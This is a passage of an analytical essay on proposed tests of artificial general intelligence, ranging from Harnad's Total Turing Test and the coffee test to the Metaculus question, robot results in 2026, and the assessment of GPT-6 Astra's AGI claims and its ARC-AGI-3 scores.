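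This removes the main fault of the imitation game, because a machine isn't penalized for answering faster or knowing more than a person. It also tests whether the machine can learn a job during the test. Several days of work can expose failures that two hours of conversation would miss, such as forgetting what a supervisor said two days earlier.

Its weakness is that one job is a very small sample. A machine that succeeds in a call centre has shown that it can learn call centre work, but it may be unable to do bookkeeping. Ng's rule refers to "the work task" and doesn't set how many a machine has to pass. If a machine can do 80% of remote jobs, it has an 80% chance of passing a test on a job picked at random. It would have to pass tests on 14 randomly picked jobs in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that it can do more than 80% of remote jobs, and 59 in a row for the same confidence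 that it can do more than 95%. Copies of a program can take all 59 tests at once, but somebody still has to design the 59 jobs and find skilled people to compare the machine with.

The judge's freedom also makes results hard to compare. If one company's system is tested on bookkeeping and another's on event planning, a difference in their results may reflect the jobs more than the systems. Ng suggests holding a competition, and the organisers could give every entrant the same undisclosed jobs and never reuse those jobs. The test would still cover only work done through a computer, but that limit mostly fits Ng's definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

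Using sceptics as judges could reduce the number of jobs needed. They would pick the jobs they most expect the machine to fail, as in Legg's proposal to have teams spend months looking for a weak point, and passing ten of those would be more impressive than passing ten picked at random. But nobody could use the result to estimate what share of all remote work the machine can do, because the sceptics' choices wouldn't be a representative sample.

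## The Total Turing Test and its successors

Testing a machine on 59 remote jobs would not show whether it can peel a potato. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this kind of objection to the Turing test decades before language models could hold a conversation. People can do far more than exchange messages, so he proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match people at everything they can do.

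### From pen-pals to robots

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) starts from the other-minds problem. Nobody can observe another person's experiences, so each of us decides from behaviour that other people have minds. Harnad argues that a robot that behaves just as people do deserves the same benefit of the doubt. He calls Turing's original test the "pen-pal" version because the judge knows the machine only through its writing. People also recognise objects, pick them up and describe what they see, so Harnad requires the machine to do "everything that real people can do" in the world, in a way that a person can't tell from the human way. It doesn't need exceptional intelligence, since very few people have it.

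Harnad's other reason for testing everything is that partial tests are easy to pass by the wrong method. Countless false laws of motion would fit a few objects in a few situations, but hardly any would fit all motion. Suppose 1,000 machine designs can play chess, one in ten of those can also hold a conversation, and one in ten of the designs that can do both can also cook. Only ten designs can do all three, and one that relies on a trick specific to chess is unlikely to be among them. This is a good argument for broad tests of generality, whatever one thinks about minds.

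Harnad holds that no behaviour is evidence of consciousness in anyone else, and the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) saw a contradiction between this view and the proposal. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, he asks how adding robotic behaviour could improve the test. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, answers that passing would still leave the question of consciousness open, but that a judge can expose a robot more easily than a pen-pal because there is more behaviour to examine. For measuring generality, the main advantage is that the judge can sample a wider range of tasks.

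### Why words might need a body

Harnad also predicts that only a machine with a robot's abilities could pass the text test, even though the judge would never see it use them. His reason is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how words come to refer to things and not just to other words. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up one unknown word and find only more unknown words. To understand the definitions, they would have to know some of the words from experience.

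In Harnad's suggested solution, a system first learns to recognize categories of things through its senses, and the names of those categories become its basic words. It can then learn other words from descriptions. For example, a child who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the phrase "striped horse".

As support, Harnad notes that many species can act in the world without language, but none that he knows of has language without being able to act. This is weak evidence about machines, because engineers don't have to develop abilities in the order that evolution did. Harnad also imagines a judge who encloses a photo or a blue object with a letter and asks about it. A computer without sensors would have no basis for a reply.

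John Searle's Chinese room is a separate argument against the text test. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and answering Chinese letters by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. His replies could be perfect even though he understood nothing, so he concludes that a computer following the same rules would understand nothing either. Harnad accepts this but thinks the argument fails for a robot, because Searle would have to do everything that happens inside the robot to show that it doesn't really see. If he receives only the symbols its camera produces, he is leaving out part of what the robot does, and if he looks at the objects himself, he sees them.

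Searle had already considered a robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he handles come from the robot's camera and others move its arms, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean. In *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, Schweizer (2012) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in replying that this shows only that the man in the control room doesn't understand Chinese. The robot as a whole could hop on its left foot when told to in Chinese, which Searle could not do. This dispute is about understanding, so it doesn't affect a capability definition of generality, since the robot can follow the instruction whoever is right.

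### Do multimodal models refute the grounding claim?

Multimodal language models, which process pictures or sound as well as text, count against Harnad's prediction that competent conversation requires a robot's abilities. In Jones and Bergen's trial, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person, although it had no body. Llama 3.1 405B is clearer evidence because it handled only text and still passed for human in most of its games with online judges.

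Harnad's 2001 paper already contains two possible defences. One is that he meant the text test to require a machine that can correspond with many people for a lifetime, not just for five minutes. No model has shown that it can do this, but the defence will weaken as language models pass longer tests.

The other defence separates ability from understanding. Harnad calls grounding an empirical hypothesis that may be wrong, and writes that a purely symbolic system would not have a mind even if it passed the text test. This preserves his view of understanding but gives up the prediction about what machines can do, which is the part that matters for generality.

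In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) defended grounding by arguing that language models still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the real world. That defence has weakened as models have improved. By 2025, GPT-5 got nearly full marks on general knowledge tasks from Hendrycks's team, some of which tested everyday physics.

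Multimodal models make the evidence harder to interpret. They can comment on a blue object in a photo, which Harnad thought a mere computer could not do. But a defender of his view can say that these models are partly grounded, since their pictures came from cameras, and Harnad says that a computer with sensors is no longer just a computer. If so, the models' success is compatible with a need for perception but not with a need for a body that acts.

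Drawing on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Schweizer says that people who understand a word can go from things to words, such as by saying that a kebab is not a hamburger, and from words to actions, such as by finding the nearest Burger King from spoken directions. A multimodal model without a body can do much of the first with pictures, but it can't walk to the restaurant. Such models therefore don't settle whether machines need practice with a body to become good at physical tasks.

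### What each level of the hierarchy adds

In a 2001 paper, Harnad arranges the tests in a hierarchy. He doesn't count the level called t1, where the "t" stands for "toy", as a proper Turing test.

| Level | What the machine has to match | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Some part of human ability, such as chess | Nothing, as it is the starting point |
| T2 | Everything a pen-pal can do in writing, for a lifetime | Every subject that people can write about |
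| T3, the Total Turing Test | Everything people can do outwardly | Perceiving, moving and handling objects |
| T4 | The body's internal workings as well, such as the activity of neurons | Likeness in how the brain and body function |
| T5 | People in every physical respect, down to the molecules | The same biological materials |

Only the steps up to T3 add tasks. The last two add likeness, so they are irrelevant to generality under a capability definition.

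Harnad also considers T3 the decisive level, for a different reason. He imagines nine close friends of forty years who all turn out to be man-made. Three match people only in outward behaviour, three also match them in internal function, and three are made of the same biological molecules as people. He asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects readers to answer that none could. Data about the brain might still help engineers build a machine that passes T3.

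*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal representations, as well as its behaviour, should be indistinguishable from those of a brain. This is close to T4, except that the model doesn't need a body. A model could pass by matching a brain's responses to pictures, even if it couldn't do most of what a person or animal with that brain can do.

The hierarchy also doesn't measure breadth, because Harnad counts anything less than total human performance as a toy, or t1. A robot that matched people at nine tasks out of ten would be at t1 along with a chess program. Language models that pass as human in a 15-minute conversation remain at t1 until they can do so for a lifetime.

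### Likeness, appearance and the trials so far

Turing hid the machine so that its looks wouldn't count against it. Harnad thinks appearance matters less now that film audiences have grown fond of metal robots, and he objects that Turing's screen also hid many abilities. Turing had already distinguished embodied from disembodied intelligence in 1948, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The Case For Embodied Intelligence*.

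*My Robot is Smarter than Your Robot* (2012) proposes comparing an autonomous robot with one controlled by a person who gets only the robot's sensor data. Both bodies are visible, but their appearance doesn't show which one a person controls, so the judge has to go by what the robots do. However, remote control handicaps the person, as it did in the door-opening trial by Xue and colleagues.

Researchers have run small trials of this kind. The robot in *AI or Human?* (2025) could move around, recognise people, talk and handle objects, and its tasks included approaching people and collecting packages. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* reports three tests in which people tried to tell whether AIBO, Sony's robot dog, was acting by itself or under human control. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) focuses on nonverbal behaviour. These trials cover very little of what people can do.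 Nobody seems to have run the Total Turing Test itself, and Harnad's requirement that it last a lifetime makes it impractical.

Even if someone ran the Total Turing Test (T3), a failure would be weak evidence that the machine lacks breadth, because the machine has to resemble a person as well as be capable. Harnad includes facial expressions in T3 and thinks that blushing and heart rate arguably belong there too. A robot that could do any job but never blushed might therefore fail, and one that could cook dinner in two minutes would have to slow down to pass. Failure wouldn't show that the machine lacks a mind either. Harnad acknowledges that blind people have minds, but he wants to model the typical case first.

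The cognitive scientist Robert French thinks that even the text test requires a machine to be too much like a human. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he argues that only something with a human body and a human life could pass it if the judges were rigorous, so the robot version is unnecessary. He compares the Turing test to a test of strength that uses a 25-tonne rock. Passing would prove that someone was strong, but nobody would ever pass, so the test couldn't identify strong people. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes concludes that passing the Turing test is not a sensible goal for AI.

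Harnad can reply that he needs likeness because he wants to explain the human mind. Someone defining AGI could keep the range of tasks in T3 and replace "indistinguishable" with a standard of performance, such as doing each task at least as well as a typical adult. That range would be what one ordinary person can do, because Harnad's judges only have to mistake the machine for a person.

### Schweizer's test of a kind of machine

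In *The Truly Total Turing Test*, Schweizer (1998) argues that the Total Turing Test is too weak because the robot enters a world in which people have already developed language, schools and board games. He wants to test a kind of machine rather than a single example. A kind passes if a community of such machines could create its own language and culture, starting with no more than people's ancestors had before they could speak.

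A chess program can beat every human player, but people invented games, chess and the program itself. Intelligent Martians would pass Schweizer's test before meeting any human, because their species would have developed a culture independently.

Schweizer's 2012 paper adds an argument about meaning. Most English speakers can't distinguish gold from a convincing lookalike, but their word "gold" still refers to gold because they belong to a community that includes experts who can. A robot with English installed at the factory has no history in that community. He allows that it might become a real member after years among people. Even then, it would depend on a language and culture that a different kind of mind had produced.

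As a definition of generality, this test includes the ability to invent new kinds of task, which most tests neglect. Strangely, though, a robot that could do every human job and learn any new one would fail if its kind could never have invented language. Researchers would also learn little about today's language models from the test, because these models learn from human writing. To start from nothing, researchers would have to train a new system without that writing, which would test a method of learning rather than the model people use.

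The practical problems are just as serious. Nobody appears to have run the test, and people took many thousands of years to do what it requires. Simulation might shorten the process, but the judges would have to recognise a language and culture they didn't share. Schweizer describes a kind of machine as either capable of developing language and culture or not, but observers could still record intermediate stages, such as shared signals, teaching and grammar.

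### Ortiz's construction tasks

Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, made a much more practical proposal. His physically embodied Turing test (2016) covers language, perception, reasoning and action. One possible task is building something from a bag of parts. Scientific American calls his proposal the Construction Challenge and notes that Turing's test omitted perception and physical action. Nautilus describes a similar test, jokingly called "The IKEA Challenge", in which a robot reads the instructions, chooses the right piece and holds it in place while a human teammate turns the screw.

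Construction suits this purpose because the robot has to use all four abilities together. A robot that misreads the diagram will pick up the wrong piece, and even if it reads the diagram correctly, it may hold the piece at the wrong angle. Judges can see whether the finished shelf stands up, so they don't need to decide whether the robot seems human, and a robot wouldn't be penalized for working faster than any person.

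The test would be easy to grade. Judges could count the steps that a robot completes, or give it more parts and vaguer instructions each time. But the score would only measure how well the robot builds things. A robot that had practised on a thousand furniture kits might score well and still be unable to make soup. With unfamiliar parts, a robot would be less likely to succeed through practice alone, but the test still wouldn't show whether it could do unrelated tasks, such as calming a frightened patient.

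Ortiz's proposal seems never to have led to a full competition. Nautilus reports that Gary Marcus hoped to combine Ortiz's test with others in a "Turing Decathlon". That would be closer to a test of generality, though the organisers would have to choose the events and decide whether a very good result in one could make up for failing another.

### Animal skills as a graded route

Zador and colleagues propose starting with animals. In their embodied Turing test, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The tests would progress from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates.

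They reason that animals have been developing perception and movement for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Most of the work of building general AI would then be matching animals, and the step from there to human intelligence would be much smaller. But evolutionary time is a poor guide to engineering difficulty, since language models learned to converse before any machine could imitate a beaver convincingly.

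In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing the test. Researchers have begun some of the groundwork for the simpler animals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes an ongoing project to connect a simulation of the fruit fly's nervous system, based on a complete wiring diagram, to a simulated body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) restates the test for such virtual animals, which would have to be indistinguishable from real ones when observed in a virtual environment.

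Few people could tell a normal beaver from a slightly odd one, so the judging would depend largely on data. Zador and colleagues suggest comparing the machine with recordings of the species' ethogram, a catalogue of its natural behaviours. Biologists compiled this task list for other purposes, so a developer can't easily divide the tasks to suit a product. The list also allows a partial score. If a mouse's ethogram had 40 entries and an artificial mouse reproduced 30 of them, its breadth would be 75% of a mouse's.

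Grades across species are less meaningful because animals can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. A machine that passes as a squirrel but not as a beaver is neither more nor less general than one that does the reverse. As in Harnad's test, a machine must also resemble what it imitates, so one that could jump farther than any squirrel would have to limit its jumps to pass. Since no other animal has human language, even a machine that passed for every other species might be unable to read a recipe.

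Zador and colleagues expect that a system that reproduces one species faithfully might be easy to adapt to others, perhaps even to humans. Researchers could check this by training an artificial beaver to behave like a squirrel and comparing how much practice it needs with how much an untrained system needs. If the beaver needed much less, that would be evidence of general physical skill, which its ability to build dams would not be on its own.

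## Kitchen, classroom and workplace tests, and how robots do on them

Tests based on ordinary chores and jobs avoid a fault of both the Total Turing Test and the animal tests, because the machine only has to do the work and doesn't have to resemble whoever usually does it. The proposed tasks range from making a cup of coffee to doing every paid job.

### Coffee in an unfamiliar house

The best-known of these tests is based on a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that no robot would ever be able to "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee", as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) recounts in a 2013 post on definitions of AGI. Participants in a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee turned the prediction into a test, and Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the rules in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

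The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to knock or ring, explain why it has come, and wait to be invited in. Then it has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

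Adams and colleagues list some situations the robot might face. It may have to follow someone's gesture toward a cupboard, avoid a pet, or respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door. Some equipment may be incomplete, and the robot would have to work out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

One chore can require this much because nobody prepares it for the robot. In most robotics experiments, the researchers define the task and set out the objects, but here the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them. It also has to complete many steps in a row, which makes recovering from errors important. Suppose the visit has ten stages and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, it will serve coffee on 60% of visits. If it notices half its mistakes and can retry those stages once, the figure rises to 77%.

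Small changes in wording make the test much easier. A version that MIRI attributes to Goertzel and colleagues requires a robot to "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". It does not require the robot to explain itself at the door or serve the coffee to anyone's taste. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house in Silicon Valley. A developer could map that house and practise on its coffee machine, which would remove most of the difficulty.

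Marcus extended the idea from making coffee to a whole occupation. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered Musk a bet in 2022 on what AI would be able to do in 2029, and one of the five tasks was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". This tests far more skills than making coffee does, because a cook has to handle many ingredients and tools and get several things ready at the same time. Wadhwa (2022), who backed Marcus's side of the bet and wrote about it with him, changed the wording to "any old random kitchen".

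The other four tasks were explaining what happens in a film, answering questions about a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting published mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Musk would win if AI managed any three of the five, so a system could win the bet for him without doing the kitchen task. Marcus later specified that a single system had to do all three. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus explains that his later bet with Miles Brundage left out all physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

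### How a narrow system could pass

Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. A developer could give the robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but couldn't program the movements for every combination of counter, cupboard and jar. They concluded that the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore.

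The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives an earlier version of this argument. It says that programming most of the skills by hand would be possible, but that building a coffee maker into the robot would be cheaper. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. The cost is a good reason for someone who wants coffee not to hand-code the skills, but it is a weaker reason for a company that wants to announce AGI, which might be willing to spend years and a lot of money on one chore.

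Narrow training has also become cheaper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes an experiment in which AI coding agents developed control programs for real robots without human help. They reached 99% success on single tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, and larger teams of agents did better. If software can train a robot for one chore after another, a developer no longer needs a robot with general learning skills to pass a test on one of them. (The robot and the agents together might still count as general under Shanahan's definition, if they could learn any chore that a person can.)

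MIRI points out that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, since it has to act quickly in a complex and uncertain world. But Google made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in high detail beforehand. A company could similarly prepare a robot to make coffee by recording demonstrations in thousands of kitchens. The robot might then succeed in a kitchen it had never seen but be unable to make toast.

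Adding more tasks doesn't completely solve this. Adams and colleagues warn that a developer could handle a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a collection of specialised programs and a simple rule for choosing between them. They recommend testing systems on a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a place the developers don't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

A tester could also make the coffee test harder to game by adding a surprise chore. After the robot serves the coffee, the householder might draw a task from a sealed envelope, such as watering the plants or finding a pair of glasses. The number of homes matters too, because a robot that can cope with half of all homes has an even chance of passing in one. A robot would have to pass in 29 randomly chosen homes in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that it can cope with more than 90% of homes.

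Even then, Morris and colleagues' view of Marcus's five tasks seems right for the coffee test too. They think that failing some of the tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but they doubt that passing is enough to show that it is one.

### The robot student

Goertzel proposed a test that would take years. According to MIRI, he would accept that AGI exists once a robot has earned a degree from a human university, attending its classes "in the same way as humans". The robot would have to learn new material, remember it from one term to the next, meet deadlines and work with other students. The test would also record partial success, because a robot that left after two years would have a transcript of the courses it had passed.

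The degree determines how much physical ability the test requires. A mathematics student mainly reads, writes and sits exams, while a nursing student has to lift patients and give injections. The degree also affects how much the robot has to learn. A language model trained on the textbooks could pass many courses without learning anything new.

Adams and colleagues describe a school version without robotics. The machine attends a real high school class as a character in a virtual classroom, which the students see on a large screen. It gets its textbooks in electronic form, and if it can't recognise speech or gestures, hidden staff can do that for it. The evaluators consider how it approaches problems as well as whether it solves them. To learn what a written exam would not reveal, they also survey its classmates about its social behaviour and measure whether its presence affects how much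 they learn.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson's 2005 employment test covers the widest range of work. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes its rule that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test gives a graded measure of breadth. The coffee test is a small part of it, because any housekeeper could make the coffee.

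Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, illustrates the range of an American list of more than 1,500 jobs with 22 examples. Eight of them are mainly manual: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. A system that could do all the others would score 14 out of 22, or 64%. But library assistants, tour guides, security guards and shop assistants usually have to work in person too. Without those four jobs, a system with no body could score at most 10 out of 22, or 45%.

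These percentages give every job title the same weight, so geographers count as much as shop assistants, although far more people work in shops.

Nilsson expected many jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making had, so he asked whether machines could do a job rather than whether they had taken it over. MIRI suggests making a fixed list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for truck drivers. No person could pass them all, but MIRI argues that an AGI could train itself for each job much faster than a person could.

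The fraction of jobs also doesn't show whether one system did them all. A thousand specialised machines could each do one job and together get a high score. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. To measure generality, an evaluator therefore has to calculate the fraction for each system separately.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked experts to judge how well AI and robots could do 13 tasks from six occupations, in small studies described in its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. The tasks involved reasoning, language and physical skill. The experts answered online surveys and didn't watch machines do the work, so the results depend on how well they knew both the machines and the jobs.

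### The Metaculus question

Metaculus combines four tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). According to a copy of the rules on the prediction site Manifold, "a single unified software system" has to be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and try to expose it, and in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text.
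- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each subject.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A system that fails to build the car can't make up for it with excellent programming. The exam, though, has become more lenient about weak subjects. By March 2026 Metaculus had dropped the minimum score for each one, as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. A system could now pass the 57-subject exam with 91% in 56 subjects and 34% in the last.

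The model car adds a physical task, but the test does not depend entirely on hardware because the rules assume that the system has suitable actuators. The task is demanding, but one successful demonstration is enough. If a robot succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average, a developer who runs 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to publish. The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers confidently and credibly state that their system meets all the criteria.

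"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its exam answers, or name the parts and report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together. But a language model controlling those programs might still give such explanations, so judges would have to examine how the system works.

In March 2026 the forecasters' median date was September 2032, two months later than their median in August 2025. Forecasters on the same site gave a date about three years earlier for a machine passing a long, hostile Turing test. This difference may mean that forecasters expect the assembly task to take longest, although the two questions have different rules and different forecasters.

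Building with Lego may be the closest robots have come to the assembly task. Generalist AI's *The Robots Build Now, Too* shows a robot that chooses each brick, turns it the right way round and presses it into place, with one system converting camera images directly into movements. Generalist AI acknowledges limits to how far this ability generalises. A model car is also harder because its parts have many shapes and fit together in different ways.

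### Levels of embodied AGI

Some researchers grade physical ability instead of setting a pass mark. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes five levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At level 1, a robot helps with a limited set of elementary tasks. At level 5, it does open-ended tasks independently and behaves much as a person would. The levels between them require progressively more capability on four dimensions. Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between levels 1 and 2, and found that they fell well short of level 3 on all four dimensions.

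*From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots and other embodied AI in healthcare, uses its own five levels to grade perception, learning, generalisation across tasks, and interaction with people. A system may be at different levels on different dimensions. At level 3, "adaptive", a system combines several kinds of sensory information over several steps. At level 5, "professional", it notices subtle changes in its surroundings and understands abstract information such as emotions.

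This is a problem for both schemes, because a single level combines breadth with other qualities. A hospital robot could read patients' emotions very well and still be able to do only one job. The grade for generalisation across tasks is the most relevant to measuring generality, and it should appear separately.

A tester can also measure breadth directly, by changing one aspect of a task at a time. In this invented example, two robots have learned to make coffee in the same training kitchen:

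| What the tester changes | Robot A's success rate | Robot B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 85% |
| The mugs and coffee packets | 90% | 80% |
| The kitchen | 35% | 75% |
| The instructions, such as "half a cup, in the blue mug" | 20% | 70% |
| The chore | 0% | 40% |

A demonstration in the training kitchen would make Robot A look better, but Robot B is much more general.

### What robots could do in 2026

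Most published results for robots resemble the first row of that table. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain looked separately at how reliably robots did each task and whether the ability transferred to new objects and places. They found that developers rarely demonstrated transfer, and advise readers not to assume it.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence of breadth |
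|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use, with over 99% reliability | Thousands of kinds of object, but in a space designed for the robot |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab, with about 95% accuracy over an hour | No transfer to other types of package |
| Inserting keys, earphones or shoelaces | Severe limits even in the lab | No transfer to new objects or places |
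| Folding laundry and tidying | The household tasks closest to real use | Transfer to new homes and new objects |
| Cooking | Separate skills only, such as grilling meat or making a sandwich | No complete recipe such as pasta or salad |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One type of plank, with a person driving the screws |

The laundry and tidying results are the most relevant to the coffee test, because the company Physical Intelligence tried its robots in homes they hadn't seen before. But Rivière and Denain note that some harder kinds of transfer remained unsolved even for these chores, including using unfamiliar appliances and coping with objects in an unexpected state, such as dishes with dried-on food. In the coffee test, a robot would have to use an unfamiliar coffee machine.

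Physical Intelligence has also tested robots on the Robot Olympics, a set of tasks that includes unlocking a door with a key. The robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and for most of the tasks the company collected only less than nine hours of task-specific training data. However, the robot that used the key turned it the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that it had learned those particular locks.

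Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. This matters less for the coffee test, which has no time limit, but a slow robot could easily fail at cooking if it takes too long and the food burns.

Some evidence suggests that broad training helps even with specific tasks. The Toyota Research Institute compared robots trained for one task with a model that had first learned from many kinds of data and then practised the same task. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialists should do better, at least when the tasks have a lot in common. But broad training had not yet removed the need to practise hard tasks, since the best results on them still came after such practice.

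### Which tests anyone has tried

Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of these five tests exactly as worded. The AGI Society lists the coffee, robot-student and employment tests in its September 2026 review of GPT-6 Astra, and notes that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities researchers have proposed testing. The table shows the closest results for each test.

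| Test | Nearest result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in an unfamiliar house | Tidying and folding laundry in new homes | Working an unfamiliar machine, and dealing with the householder |
| Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Grilling meat, making a sandwich | Whole meals and new recipes |
| Robot college student | Language models' results on written exams | Attending classes and completing a degree |
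| Employment test | Expert ratings of 13 tasks from six occupations | Machines doing whole jobs |
| Metaculus question | A robot building with Lego | Assembling the car, and passing all four parts with one system |

The coffee test would be the cheapest to run, since it needs only a robot and some willing householders. A company whose robot could pass in 29 homes in a row would have a strong commercial reason to publish the result, so the lack of a published trial is some evidence that robots can't yet pass the test reliably.

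## Judging a claim that AGI has been reached

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two executives declared that AGI had arrived. Neither defined AGI, so it was unclear whether their claims required Astra to be able to make coffee in a stranger's house, which nobody had shown it could do. The claims are a useful test case because there is plenty of evidence about the model, and the hard part is deciding what that evidence has to show.

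### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the more cautious claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given before the launch, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He expected AI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, but he wasn't sure which. He also said that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it hadn't happened that way. His claim is therefore partly a prediction about what people will call AGI, which an opinion poll could test better than a benchmark.

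The AGI Society quotes a stronger line from Brockman, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links to the same interview, but the published transcript doesn't contain that line. He may have said it elsewhere, but anyone relying on the quote should find its source first.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Between the two, he called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.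 Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to check his claim carefully, but doesn't make it false.

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which reported scores for Astra including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society's main independent evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the third of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. For the Turing test, the Society had only results from earlier GPT models, and it labeled them as such.

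### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People with no training solved every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

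The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes:

Score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 20 actions where a person needed 10 gets 25% for that level, and later levels count for more. The total is therefore not the share of games solved. A model that finished every level but always used 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%.

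The result also depends on which person the AI is compared with. The Decoder describes the standard as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median of the people who completed the level. Suppose the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and an AI 25. The AI would beat the median player but score 64% against the second-best. The best-known comparison between Astra and people, in which Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, uses the median.

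Counting actions is a sensible way to measure how quickly a system learns within a game, but it leaves out what the system practised beforehand. Chollet's own definition of intelligence accounts for earlier experience, so a full assessment would also have to consider how many similar games Astra was trained on.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. It is in the position of a chess player who forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad. The other harness, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both with several settings for how much the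 model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting made little difference with the adapter, so most of the gap between the two harnesses seems to come from the memory available to the model.

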